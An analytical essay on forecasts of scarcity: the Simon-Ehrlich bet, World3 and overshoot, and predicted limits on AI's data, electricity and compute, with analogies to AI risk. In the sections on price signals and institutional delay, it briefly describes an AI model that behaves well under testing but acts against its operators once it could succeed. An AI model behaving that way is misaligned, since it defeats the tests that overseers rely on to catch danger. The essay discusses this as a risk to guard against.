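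Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any period longer than a year. He and two colleagues, the physicist John Holdren and the ecologist John Harte, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon had first proposed a bet of $10,000, but the contract of October 1980 covered $1,000 worth of metal, $200 of each, for ten years. Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of this basket rose, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if the price fell.

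World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but the price of the basket fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Pooley and Tupy report that the real price had dropped by 36%, which matches the payment if the two sides settled in 1990 dollars. US consumer prices had risen by about 58%, so the original $1,000 was worth about $1,580, and 36.5% of that is $576.

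*Better lucky than good*, which analyses the bet as a financial trade, points out that Simon was in effect selling the metals short. A short seller gains when prices fall but can lose without limit when they rise. Simon was confident enough to accept worse terms than his opponents: Ehrlich's side could lose at most the value of the basket, while Simon would have owed $2,000 in real terms if metal prices had tripled.

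### Would Simon have won in other decades?

The timing helped Simon, because commodity prices were very high in 1980. Tin fell the most, partly because an international agreement that had propped up its price collapsed in 1985. A single ten-year bet is therefore weak evidence about whether metals are becoming scarcer.

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. He would have won 59.5% of the 84 bets over 25 years. The period from 1980 to 1990 was one of his 15 worst decades, and 1998 to 2008 was his best.

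Pooley and Tupy replied that the price of a resource should be compared with people's income. They extended the data to 2019 and divided the metal prices by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers to find the working time needed to buy the basket. The original contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when it ended, so they did a second count that left out war years.

| Price measure | Ten-year bets | Share won by Simon |
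|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for inflation (Kiel and colleagues) | 99 | 38.4% |
| Relative to hourly pay (Pooley and Tupy) | 110 | 54.2% |
| Relative to hourly pay, without war years | 73 | 69.9% |

The first two results are close to a coin toss. The periods overlap, since a bet starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one starting in 1951, and the whole record contains only about 11 separate decades. The 69.9% is less convincing than it looks because Pooley and Tupy count the War on Terror as a war, which removes bets ending in the 2000s, when prices boomed and Ehrlich would have done very well.

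The long-run trend is more informative than the number of wins. From 1900 to 2019, the dollar price of the basket and American consumer prices both rose about 30-fold, so the real price barely changed, although the world's population grew almost fivefold and each person used more metal. Hourly pay rose about 236-fold, so an hour of work bought nearly eight times as much metal in 2019 as in 1900. Ehrlich expected resources to become much scarcer, but these metals did not. Simon's prediction that they would become cheaper holds only relative to wages.

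Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how scarce resources are in total. This objection matters less when prices are measured in working time, because if all resources were running out together, an hour of work should buy less and less of them.

Simon's mechanism also explains only part of the Green Revolution. Indian farmers adopted the new wheat because it was profitable, but the price of grain in 1966 didn't lead to its development. The Rockefeller Foundation had begun funding the Mexican programme in 1943, more than 20 years before the Indian crisis. If the research had started only when prices rose, the seeds would have arrived far too late for the harvest of 1968.

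### The bet that Simon refused

In the 1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) lists some, including more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, higher temperatures, more air pollution in Asia and fewer plant and animal species. Simon refused because he thought these trends were too loosely connected to human welfare. Desrochers and colleagues later found in *Care to Wager Again?* that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead on the trends that could be measured.

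Simon had a reasonable objection, since people in most countries were living longer even as carbon dioxide rose. But one difference between the two bets matters for the analogy with AI. A manufacturer who needs tungsten pays more for it when it is scarce. For most of the 20th century, no one who burned coal paid anything for its effect on the climate, so the build-up of carbon dioxide gave no one a financial incentive to find an alternative.

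Ehrlich had noted in 1968 that fossil fuels had raised atmospheric carbon dioxide by about 15% in a century and that a few degrees of warming could melt the polar ice. He added that dust and clouds might cool the planet, and that nobody could yet predict the overall result. This was one of his most cautious passages, and it has held up far better than his famine forecast.

### The cost of acting on the warning

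Ehrlich wanted governments to control population, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". India went furthest in this direction during the Emergency of 1975–77, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties. Officials had quotas to fill, and some withheld wages or services from men who refused a vasectomy. A 1977 NBC report included in Retro Report's documentary put the total at more than 8 million sterilisations, many of them forced. Voters removed Gandhi's government in 1977, and sterilisations fell to under a million the following year.

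Ehrlich supported compulsion, but he did not start this policy. India had run an official birth control programme since 1951, and his book describes earlier Indian proposals to sterilise all fathers of three or more children. He wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead with the plan and offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He helped make coercion respectable among educated Westerners, though it is hard to say whether fewer Indians would have suffered without his book.

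The case for blaming him for China's one-child policy is weaker. Breakthrough Journal, in a hostile essay published after his death, says he inspired the policy, but the essay gives no evidence. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child* (2008), traces the policy largely to Song Jian, a missile scientist who met European researchers in 1978 and adopted their mathematical models of population, which belonged to the same tradition as *The Limits to Growth*. By 1979, Chinese women were already having about half as many children as in 1970, after an earlier campaign that relied on later marriage and longer gaps between births.

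Perhaps the most dangerous proposal was to stop sending food to India, Egypt and other countries that the United States considered beyond hope. The United States does this in Ehrlich's cheerful scenario, and he praised the courage of those who had proposed such triage. The US government never adopted the policy. If it had done so in 1968, people would have died in India, which was about to double its wheat harvest.

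In his last chapter, Ehrlich considered the possibility that he was wrong. He argued that acting would do no harm even if he was, because people would still be better fed and better housed. That was true of agricultural research and of contraception that people chose to use, but not of forced sterilisation or of withholding food. People make a similar argument for precautions against AI, and it too holds only for some measures. Research into how AI systems fail would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. A long worldwide ban on advanced AI would do much more harm if the warning was false, so the case for it depends far more on how likely the catastrophe is.

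### How Ehrlich defended his record

Ehrlich died in March 2026, aged 93, and never gave up his main thesis. He told Retro Report that his critics picked out "little stories" and then called him wrong when they didn't come true. This is a fair reply to criticism of his scenarios, but not to criticism of his famine forecast. In 2023 he said he had made some mistakes, "but no basic ones". A paper he co-authored, published the week he died, argued that the Earth can sustain only 2.5 billion people.

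The Conversation's *A long fuse*, a more sympathetic assessment, quotes Ehrlich as saying that the book's weakness was paying too little attention to overconsumption and inequality. It credits him with getting much right about population growth, but concludes that he underestimated human ingenuity and how far birth rates would fall. A good harvest can't count against a forecaster who says that people are living beyond what the planet can sustain but no longer says when the consequences will come. That claim might still be true, but it is different from the forecast Ehrlich made in 1968.

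### AI problems with and without a price

Rising prices can ease a shortage of chips, electricity, data or skilled engineers, though perhaps slowly, as with coal and oil. A forecast that leaves this out repeats Ehrlich's mistake. The history of dwarf wheat suggests that rising prices work best when somebody has already done the research.

The price mechanism also helps correct many everyday faults in AI systems. If a coding assistant keeps introducing errors, customers notice and switch to a competitor, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. This works because the harm reaches the buyer early and the buyer can go elsewhere.

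Warnings of catastrophe concern cases that lack at least one of these features. A model might behave well in tests and in ordinary use, but act against its operators once it could succeed. Until then, it would sell for as much as a trustworthy one. If someone used an AI system to design a virus, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer. Nothing runs short beforehand in either case, so no rising price prompts people to look for a remedy.

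Legal liability could supply part of the missing price, but it fails for the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion might sell a product with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would therefore have little financial reason to spend $50 billion on removing the danger, even though this would prevent 20 times as much in expected damage.

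Financial markets might give some warning. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people who expected either explosive growth or extinction would save less and borrow more, which would push up long-term interest rates. In Simon's argument, a high price shows that there is a problem and pays whoever solves it. High interest rates would also show a problem, but they wouldn't pay anyone to make AI safer.

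Governments can create a price where none exists, as Britain did when it charged power companies for carbon emissions. They could, for example, require AI developers to insure against harm to third parties, and insurers would charge less for systems they judged safer. But the insurers would have to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened, so the premiums would depend on the same disputed forecasts as the warnings.

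## The Limits to Growth and models of overshoot

Simon's case against Ehrlich assumed that people respond to a shortage before it does lasting damage. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented a computer model of the world, World3, in which the response usually comes too late. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from an earlier model by the engineer Jay Forrester. They did the work for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, businesspeople and officials. The team concluded that the world would reach its limits within a hundred years if growth trends continued unchanged, and thought the most probable result was a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industry.

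### How World3 works

World3 tracks five quantities: population, capital (mainly factories and machinery), food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for new factories. Deaths and wear on machinery counteract these loops.

The five quantities also affect one another. Industry supplies fertiliser and tractors, which raise harvests. It also supplies hospitals and schools, which lower death rates and, a generation or two later, birth rates. But it uses up minerals and pollutes. As mines run down, companies need more machinery to extract the same amount of metal, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests.

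Many of these effects take time. Some pollutants take up to 20 years to cause visible illness. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after families shrink to replacement size, because many young people have yet to have children. Meadows and colleagues compared the world to a blindfolded driver who steers by a passenger's instructions and can travel safely only by going slowly.

### Overshoot in a small example

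Suppose a river can absorb the waste of 100 factories. The owners start with 25 factories and check a reading of the water every ten years. If the reading shows room for more, they double the number of factories. If it shows the river at or over its limit, they set the number to the limit shown. Too much waste kills the organisms that break it down, so each factory above the limit permanently lowers that limit by a quarter of a factory over the next ten years.

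| Year | Factories, with current readings | Factories, with readings ten years old | River's limit in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| 60 | 100 | 75 | 61 |
| 100 | 100 | 55 | 52 |

Growth stops at the limit if the factory owners have current readings of the river. If the readings are old, the owners in year 20 see the river as it was with 50 factories, so they double the number again. Later they cut back repeatedly, but each time the limit has already fallen further, and they end up with about half as many factories as the river could have supported.

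If growth continues until the signal arrives, the system reaches 2^(delay/doubling time) times the limit. Here both are ten years, so it reaches twice the limit. With a 20-year delay, it would reach four times the limit. If the number of factories took 20 years to double, a ten-year delay would take the system to only 1.4 times the limit. The faster the system grows, the further a given delay lets it overshoot.

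### The runs and their purpose

The standard run covers 1900 to 2100 and assumes no great change in people's values or in how the world economy works. It also assumes that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. But use keeps growing, and industry collapses well before 2100. Population rises for a while longer, then falls as food and health services fail. The team next added technological improvements, most of them starting in 1975.

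| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| As above, with a quarter of the new material per unit of output | Pollution |
| As above, with a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Food shortage |
| As above, with twice the farm yield | Pollution |
| As above, with perfect birth control | Eroded soil, depleted resources and pollution together |

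These improvements fail because each happens only once. If industry pollutes a quarter as much per unit of output, output can double twice before total pollution is back where it was. At 7% growth a year, that takes about 20 years.

In the stabilised run, the team combined similar technologies with an end to growth. Births equalled deaths from 1975, and from 1990 investment only replaced worn-out capital. Average income then levelled off at about $1,800 a year, three times the world average at the time and half the American average. A less abrupt version, with two-child families, also stayed stable, at a lower standard of living. When the team started the less abrupt policies in 2000 instead of 1975, shortages returned before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the simulated world used about as many resources as it would have used in 125 years if the policies had started in 1975.

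Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They wanted to know the general pattern the world would follow, in the way that we know a ball thrown upwards will fall but not exactly where it will land. They also said that the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends, because people would behave differently in a collapse. They therefore had the least confidence in the falling part of each curve, which made the book famous.

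But *The Limits to Growth* also states that, without a major change in the system, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This is a conditional forecast with a deadline of 2072.

Critics often test the book against a different claim. Bailey writes in Reason's *The Club of Rome's New Malthusianism-Lite Report* that the 1972 team projected the exhaustion of oil, copper, tin and other resources before 2000. The book does contain a table with such dates, which shows how long known reserves would last if use kept growing (20 years for oil and 21 for copper). The next column assumes five times the known reserves and gives 50 and 48 years. The standard run is not based on either column.

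### What the critics found missing

In a 1973 paper called "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", the economist William Nordhaus complained that Forrester had drawn none of the relationships in his earlier model from actual data. Forrester replied that Nordhaus had compared single relationships in the model with real-world figures that reflected several influences at once. Ugo Bardi's *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011), which defends the 1972 book, treats Nordhaus's paper as an attack on that book too.

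World3 used more data than its predecessor, but some of its important links were guesses. The team had almost no evidence on how global pollution affects life expectancy, so they assumed that ten times the 1970 level would have almost no effect and 100 times would have a large one. They defended this by saying that they had tried several curves and the general pattern stayed the same.

Also in 1973, a group at the University of Sussex published *Models of Doom*, in which Christopher Freeman called World3 "Malthus with a computer". The group objected that the model had no prices of the kind Simon relied on. They also added yearly technological improvement in the areas where the MIT team had omitted it, and found that collapse could be postponed indefinitely.

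Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, worked out how much progress it would take. In his simplified economy, 60% of income goes to labour, 20% to capital, 10% to land and 10% to natural resources. Population grows at rate n, the use of resources shrinks at rate μ as they run down, and technology improves at rate h. Output per person then rises only if

h > 0.2n + 0.1μ

The 0.2 is the combined share of land and resources, which don't grow with population. With n at 1% a year and μ at 0.5%, technology has to improve by more than 0.25% a year for income per person to grow. Nordhaus put the historical rate in rich countries at 1 to 2%. Over a century, income per person in this economy falls by 27% without technological progress and rises about 2.5-fold with progress of 1% a year.

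Changing one number in the model from zero to 0.3% turns permanent decline into permanent growth, which is a serious problem for Meadows and colleagues' claim that the model's structure matters much more than its exact numbers.

Nordhaus's formula also relies on the questionable assumption that firms can always make up for a shrinking resource with enough labour and capital. If every unit of output needs some minimum amount of the resource, output must eventually shrink with it. Nordhaus accepted this and wrote that a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". He concluded that only evidence about substitution and technical progress could settle the dispute.

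Nordhaus also considered a pollutant that builds up. If each unit of output emits an amount v, nature removes a fraction a of the stock each year, and disaster follows once the stock exceeds P*, then the largest sustainable output is aP*/v. Cleaner production can raise this limit, but more labour, capital or minerals can't. He thought pollution limits were more likely to constrain growth than shortages of raw materials, either because cleaning up becomes too expensive or because societies lack "the political will or skill" to act.

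He showed that a growing economy need not hit a resource limit. But his growth formula contains no delays, and he set overshoot aside in a footnote, so he did not show that growth would stop smoothly if the economy did hit one.

### How the authors replied

The Limits to Growth (1972) already contained part of the reply to its critics. The team left out a general variable for technology because a contraceptive and an oil rig affect the world in different ways. They argued that new technology takes time to spread and has side effects, and that politicians who reject a formal model will rely on a vaguer one in their heads. In their response to the Sussex group, they attributed much of the disagreement to different views of humanity's place in nature.

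Twenty years later, in *Beyond the Limits*, Meadows, Meadows and Randers (1992) still thought collapse was the most likely result if nothing changed, though not the only possible future. Critics found a new example of careless use of data in the sequel, which proposed a sustainable world with industrial output of $350 per person a year and described this as roughly South Korea's level. Nordhaus pointed out that South Korea's output per person was $7,190. Dennis Meadows told him that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but Nordhaus still found it far too low.

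The 2004 edition responded to the critics more directly. It included runs in which technology improves by up to 4% a year wherever the simulated world needs it, after a delay and at a cost. With such progress in every sector, the model produces a moderate decline instead of a collapse. This concedes much of the Sussex group's point, since the outcome now depends on how fast people can develop and install new technology.

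### Comparing the runs with data

Several researchers have since compared World3's scenarios with what happened. The Australian physicist Graham Turner found that the standard run matched events best, according to Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* (2021). *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared newer data with four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model. The two closest were the run with doubled resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and the run with rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. In both, growth stops within about a decade.

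These results are weak evidence that a collapse is coming. The best-fitting scenario and the cause of the collapse both changed between the two studies. Of Herrington's two closest scenarios, only one contains a collapse. The stabilised run fitted worst, but Herrington reports that the differences between scenarios were "rarely big and sometimes insignificant".

The scenarios are so similar because they share the same history and diverge mainly in the decades now beginning. In the river example, the two columns for factories are identical until year 20, so data up to that year would match both perfectly and couldn't show which one the factories would follow. Population and industry kept growing for 50 years after 1972, as World3 projected, but almost any forecast that extended the existing trends would have been right about that too.

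The link between pollution and shorter lives, which causes the collapse in the doubled-resources run, remains untested. On the team's curve, even a tenfold rise in pollution would hardly shorten lives, so today's longer lifespans don't refute the link. A good match between modelled and observed pollution levels doesn't support it either. The comparison is harder still because Herrington used carbon dioxide and plastic production to represent pollution, whereas the 1972 team had in mind long-lived poisons such as lead, mercury and pesticides.

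In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted World3's inputs to fit the historical data better. Most of the peaks became higher and moved a few years later, but the model still showed overshoot and collapse in the coming decade. Because the team adjusted the numbers inside the model and kept its equations, the result shows that the old structure is compatible with recent data, but not that it is right. A stricter test would fit the model to data up to 1990, say, and then compare its forecasts for the next 30 years with those of a simple trend line.

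The standard run will soon face a better test. A commentary on Resilience takes the studies to mean that world industrial output will start to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. One good year for industry wouldn't refute the model, because *The Limits to Growth* called its exact timing meaningless. But if industry is still growing strongly in 2040, the standard run will be too wrong for a small adjustment to fix.

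Population growth may well end this century, but probably because of fewer births rather than the rising death rate in the standard run. The Club of Rome's own recent scenarios have moved in this direction. Reason reports that in both, population peaks below 9 billion in the 2050s, with no global food shortage.

### Growth that cannot last

Some limits don't depend on World3's disputed numbers. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky asks what would happen if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year. It would double every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

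One objection is that economic value isn't made of atoms, since a better song uses no more material than a worse one. Karnofsky answers this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The objection is also hard to sustain because, even if the galaxy held 10^40 people, each would need an income about 10^40 times today's average. David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that physics also sets a finite limit on the value that physical beings can place on anything.

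So growth at today's rate must end, but we can infer very little from this about the next century. Suppose the economy can never be more than a million times its present size. It could grow at 2% a year for 700 years and then level off. It could speed up to 30% a year, which Davidson calls explosive, and reach the same ceiling in 53 years. Or a war could halve it next decade, and it might never come close to the ceiling.

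Karnofsky argues that the economy can't keep growing at its present rate for another 10,000 years. Some readers replied that he should call them in a few thousand years. He explains in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, and to such an observer the present rate of growth has only just begun. His argument works against people who treat growth of a few per cent a year as normal and anything else as science fiction.

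Faster growth reaches a ceiling sooner. At 30% a year, Karnofsky's 8,200 years shrink to about 620. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to loosen resource limits at first, but thinks much faster growth could soon use up the gain. He mentions waste heat as one of the later limits, since even clean energy sources such as nuclear fusion release it.

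How soon we reach this limit depends heavily on the growth rate. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would be about 60 times as much. Energy use would reach that level in roughly 200 years if it grew 2% a year, and in 16 years if it grew 30% a year. This is a better version of the limits argument because it gives a mechanism and a rough date. But if output grew as fast as energy use, the economy would by then be 60 times its present size, so AI would have become transformative long before heat stopped the growth.

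### Delay and the control of AI

The most useful idea to take from World3 for AI is the comparison between the speed of growth and the delay in responding to it. Meadows and colleagues worried about social delays as well as physical ones, writing that technology can change quickly but political and social institutions change slowly, and almost never before the need arises.

The formula from the river example gives an estimate of how far AI could advance while governments respond. Suppose a dangerous ability first causes visible harm today, and governments need two years to pass and enforce a rule. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as METR found for the years since 2019, it will be nearly 11 times as long when the rule takes effect. If it doubles every four months, it will be 64 times as long. The rule would then apply to systems very different from the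 one that caused the harm.

This supports warnings about AI more than it supports the limits argument. In World3, growth stops because industry runs short of something it needs. Slow institutions don't deprive AI developers of anything they need, so capability can keep rising while institutions fall further behind.

One weakness of the analogy is that the owners could measure the river's limit, whereas nobody knows at what level of ability AI becomes unsafe, or whether a single such level exists. Another is that the length of tasks does not measure danger, since an AI that works 11 times as long without help could be 11 times as useful and no more harmful.

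In the example, overshoot also did lasting damage only because the waste permanently lowered the limit. Delay likewise matters most when the harm from AI can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot within hours, so a late signal matters little. It can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, or undo the release of a virus that somebody designed with the model's help.

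The third, more encouraging difference is that people can shorten many institutional delays, whereas they can't change the roughly 15 years a baby takes to grow old enough to have children. In the example with a seven-month doubling time, cutting the delay from two years to one reduces growth during the delay from a factor of 11 to a factor of 3.3. Keeping the two-year delay but slowing progress so that each doubling takes 14 months has the same effect.

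Governments or companies could shorten the delay further by agreeing in advance what they will do if a model passes a certain test, instead of waiting for an accident. That would give them something like the current readings in the first column of the table, but only if the tests detect the danger. A model that behaves well under testing and differently afterwards would give a false reading, which could be worse than a late one because it would encourage people to keep going.

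## Forecasts that AI would run out of data, power or money

AI developers could run short of training text, electricity, chips or money from investors, much as industry runs short of resources in *The Limits to Growth*. Since 1999, forecasters have calculated how much of these inputs computing would use, or when developers would run out. Some of the dates they forecast have passed and others are close, so their record is a direct test of the limits argument.

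### Half the grid for computers

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of the US electric grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. They estimated that the Internet already used 8% of US electricity, and that all computers and related equipment used 13%. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the dispute it started.

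They expected power companies to burn more coal to supply computing, not that computing would stall. Mills was science adviser to an offshoot of a coal-supply association. But their forecast depended on the premise that much more computing takes much more of some physical input, and the limits argument often depends on it too.

Their starting figures were far too high. They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts and used about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Specialists from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the US Environmental Protection Agency and an electronics trade group answered that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts. Used for 12 hours a week, the article's figure for an average Internet user, they would consume 94 kilowatt-hours a year. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey (2000) calculated that office,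 telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the electricity needed to manufacture it. He and his colleagues found that the article's estimate for the Internet alone was about eight times too high.

National statistics were also evidence against the forecast. Electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but by only 2.1% a year after that, as the Internet was spreading. If all other uses had stayed constant, total use would have had to grow by 5.7% a year for digital equipment to go from 13% of the total to half in ten years. Data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, according to Trellis. That figure excludes the computers on people's desks, but they could not have made up the other 48 percentage points needed to reach half.

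### Why demand stayed flat and then rose

The next decade seemed to settle the matter. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues argued in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that forecasters who extrapolate from demand for computing overlook gains in efficiency. Koomey, a co-author, reports in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020) that the work done by data centres, measured in virtual machines, rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours).

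By those numbers, work grew by about 26% a year while the energy per unit of work fell by about 20% a year. The two rates almost cancelled out, so a fairly small change in either would have ended the flat period.

| Yearly growth in work | Electricity use if energy per unit falls 20% a year | Electricity use if it falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | +1% a year | +13% a year |
| 40% | +12% a year | +26% a year |
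| 60% | +28% a year | +44% a year |

Some of the savings could also happen only once. Operators had cut the energy they used for cooling and other overheads, which can't fall below zero, and had moved work from half-idle servers onto fewer busy ones. Masanet and his co-authors thought that known measures could offset one more doubling of computing work after 2018, which would take three years at 26% annual growth.

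US data centres' electricity use rose from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023 as AI servers arrived (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The 2023 figure was 4.4% of the country's electricity. Berkeley Lab expects 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12%. Even 12% is below the share that Huber and Mills claimed for computers in 1999.

Berkeley Lab had helped to refute the overestimate of 1999, but a later forecast of its own was too low. According to Data Center Dynamics, the laboratory did not foresee the growth of AI servers in its 2016 report, and US data centres used more power in 2018 than in any of the report's scenarios. The lead researcher's slides, on the Environmental Law Institute's website, show that the trend in demand changed twice. An early report, written after demand had doubled, raised the possibility that it would double again by 2011, but demand became nearly flat. The 2016 report raised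 the possibility that demand would stay flat until 2020, but it roughly tripled between 2014 and 2023.

Data centres worldwide used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their demand grew by 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) projected 945 TWh for 2030 in its base case. A year later, the agency's central projection for 2030 was 950 TWh, about 3% of world electricity demand.

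AI's energy efficiency is still improving. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people now also use AI to generate video or work through long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Some of this extra energy use may be a rebound effect, though new abilities would have attracted users even without the efficiency gains.

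The failure of Huber and Mills's 1999 forecast is weak evidence that current forecasts of electricity use are too high. Their forecast started from a fourfold overestimate of the electricity computers used, whereas later estimates of actual use show that data centers' consumption has grown since 2018. Those estimates are still rough because operators disclose little.

### The cost of a better model

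In 2020 the worry was that better models would become unaffordable. For *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) gathered 1,058 research papers and compared the error rates of AI models on standard tests with the computing power the models used. On ImageNet, a test in which models label photographs, they estimated that the computing power required rises with the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate takes 2^9, or 512, times as much. Statistical theory suggests that it rises with at least the fourth power, which would mean 16 times as much.

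A second estimate, based on the hardware that researchers reported using, gave a power of about 14. At that power, cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times the computing and cost about $100 billion. With the ninth power, it would take only about 1,800 times as much. Thompson and his co-authors did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that developers would have to find much more efficient methods or see progress stall.

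The best check I know of is COCO, a test in which models locate objects in photographs. The best error rate in 2020 was 46.7%, and the projected cost of reaching 30% was 10^15 dollars, several times the world's yearly output. By 2023, Zong, Song and Liu had reported an error rate of 34% with their model Co-DETR. Under the 2020 projection, that improvement should have taken roughly three million times the computing, thousands of times more than estimates of the computing used for GPT-4, one of the largest models of that year.

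Better designs and training on other images accounted for the difference. The 2020 paper allowed for such changes, since its projections applied only "along current trends". It also estimated that three years of better algorithms had done as much as a tenfold increase in computing, but left this out of its cost projections. Like Jevons's figure for coal in 1961, the extrapolation showed that something had to change but was of little use as a forecast.

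The claim that progress depends on ever more computing has held up much better. Developers have kept buying more of it, on a scale that looked prohibitive in 2020. The IEA puts the largest technology companies' capital spending at over $400 billion in 2025, four times the projected cost of reaching the first ImageNet target, although that money pays for many models and for serving customers.

### How long human-written text will last

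Language models learn mainly from text that people have written. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated when developers would have used all of it. In the first edition, they expected high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, to run out before 2026. The 2024 revision gave a median date of 2028 for public text as a whole, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

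The revised estimate starts with the size of the web. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of text. At about four bytes per token, or word fragment, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. The median after allowing for uncertainty was 510 trillion. Developers can use only 10 to 40% of this text after removing duplicates and poor writing, but they can train on it several times, which has the same effect as having three to five times as much text. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

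The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens after 4.2 years, in 2028. If developers train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, training sets would reach that size about a year sooner.

As with Hubbert's peak, the date when the text runs out depends much more on the growth rate than on the size of the stock. Doubling the stock would delay that date by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding private messages and closed social media would delay it by only about a year and a half, leaving aside the legal and privacy problems.

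The stock of usable text also depends on how it is processed, just as the amount of recoverable oil depends on how it is extracted. Between the two editions, researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated collections, which made much "low-quality" text usable. This helped move the forecast date for running out from before 2026 to about 2028.

So far, demand for data appears to have followed the forecast. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. A year later, Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, 2.4 times as many. Some of those tokens were synthetic, meaning they were generated by other models.

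Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably overcome the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data and training methods that need less data. They never predicted that AI progress would stop in 2028, so their exhaustion date is a poor example of a failed prediction of stagnation, and it wouldn't be a successful one even if text ran out on schedule.

### Training with less human text

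Synthetic data was an obvious candidate to replace human text because models produce so much of it. OpenAI's models alone reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing. The 2024 evidence on synthetic data was most encouraging in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

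Reinforcement learning uses such checks for training. A model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the answers, and the approaches that succeeded become more likely. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that this had raised one model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71%. The model had already learned from ordinary text, but this stage of its training used no worked solutions.

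Developers also found that models answer better if they can reason at length before replying. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, generated many tokens of reasoning before its answer. This method needs little new human text but more computing for every question, so it partly relieves the shortage of data while increasing demand for chips and power.

Algorithms also became more efficient. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 6.3.

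It is less clear how well these substitutes work in law, management or the humanities, where no program can mark an answer reliably. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of recent progress, won't settle this because it relies mostly on software tasks with automatic scoring. If reinforcement learning works much worse in these fields, a data limit could still slow AI in much of the economy while its programming ability kept rising.

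### Shortages in 2026

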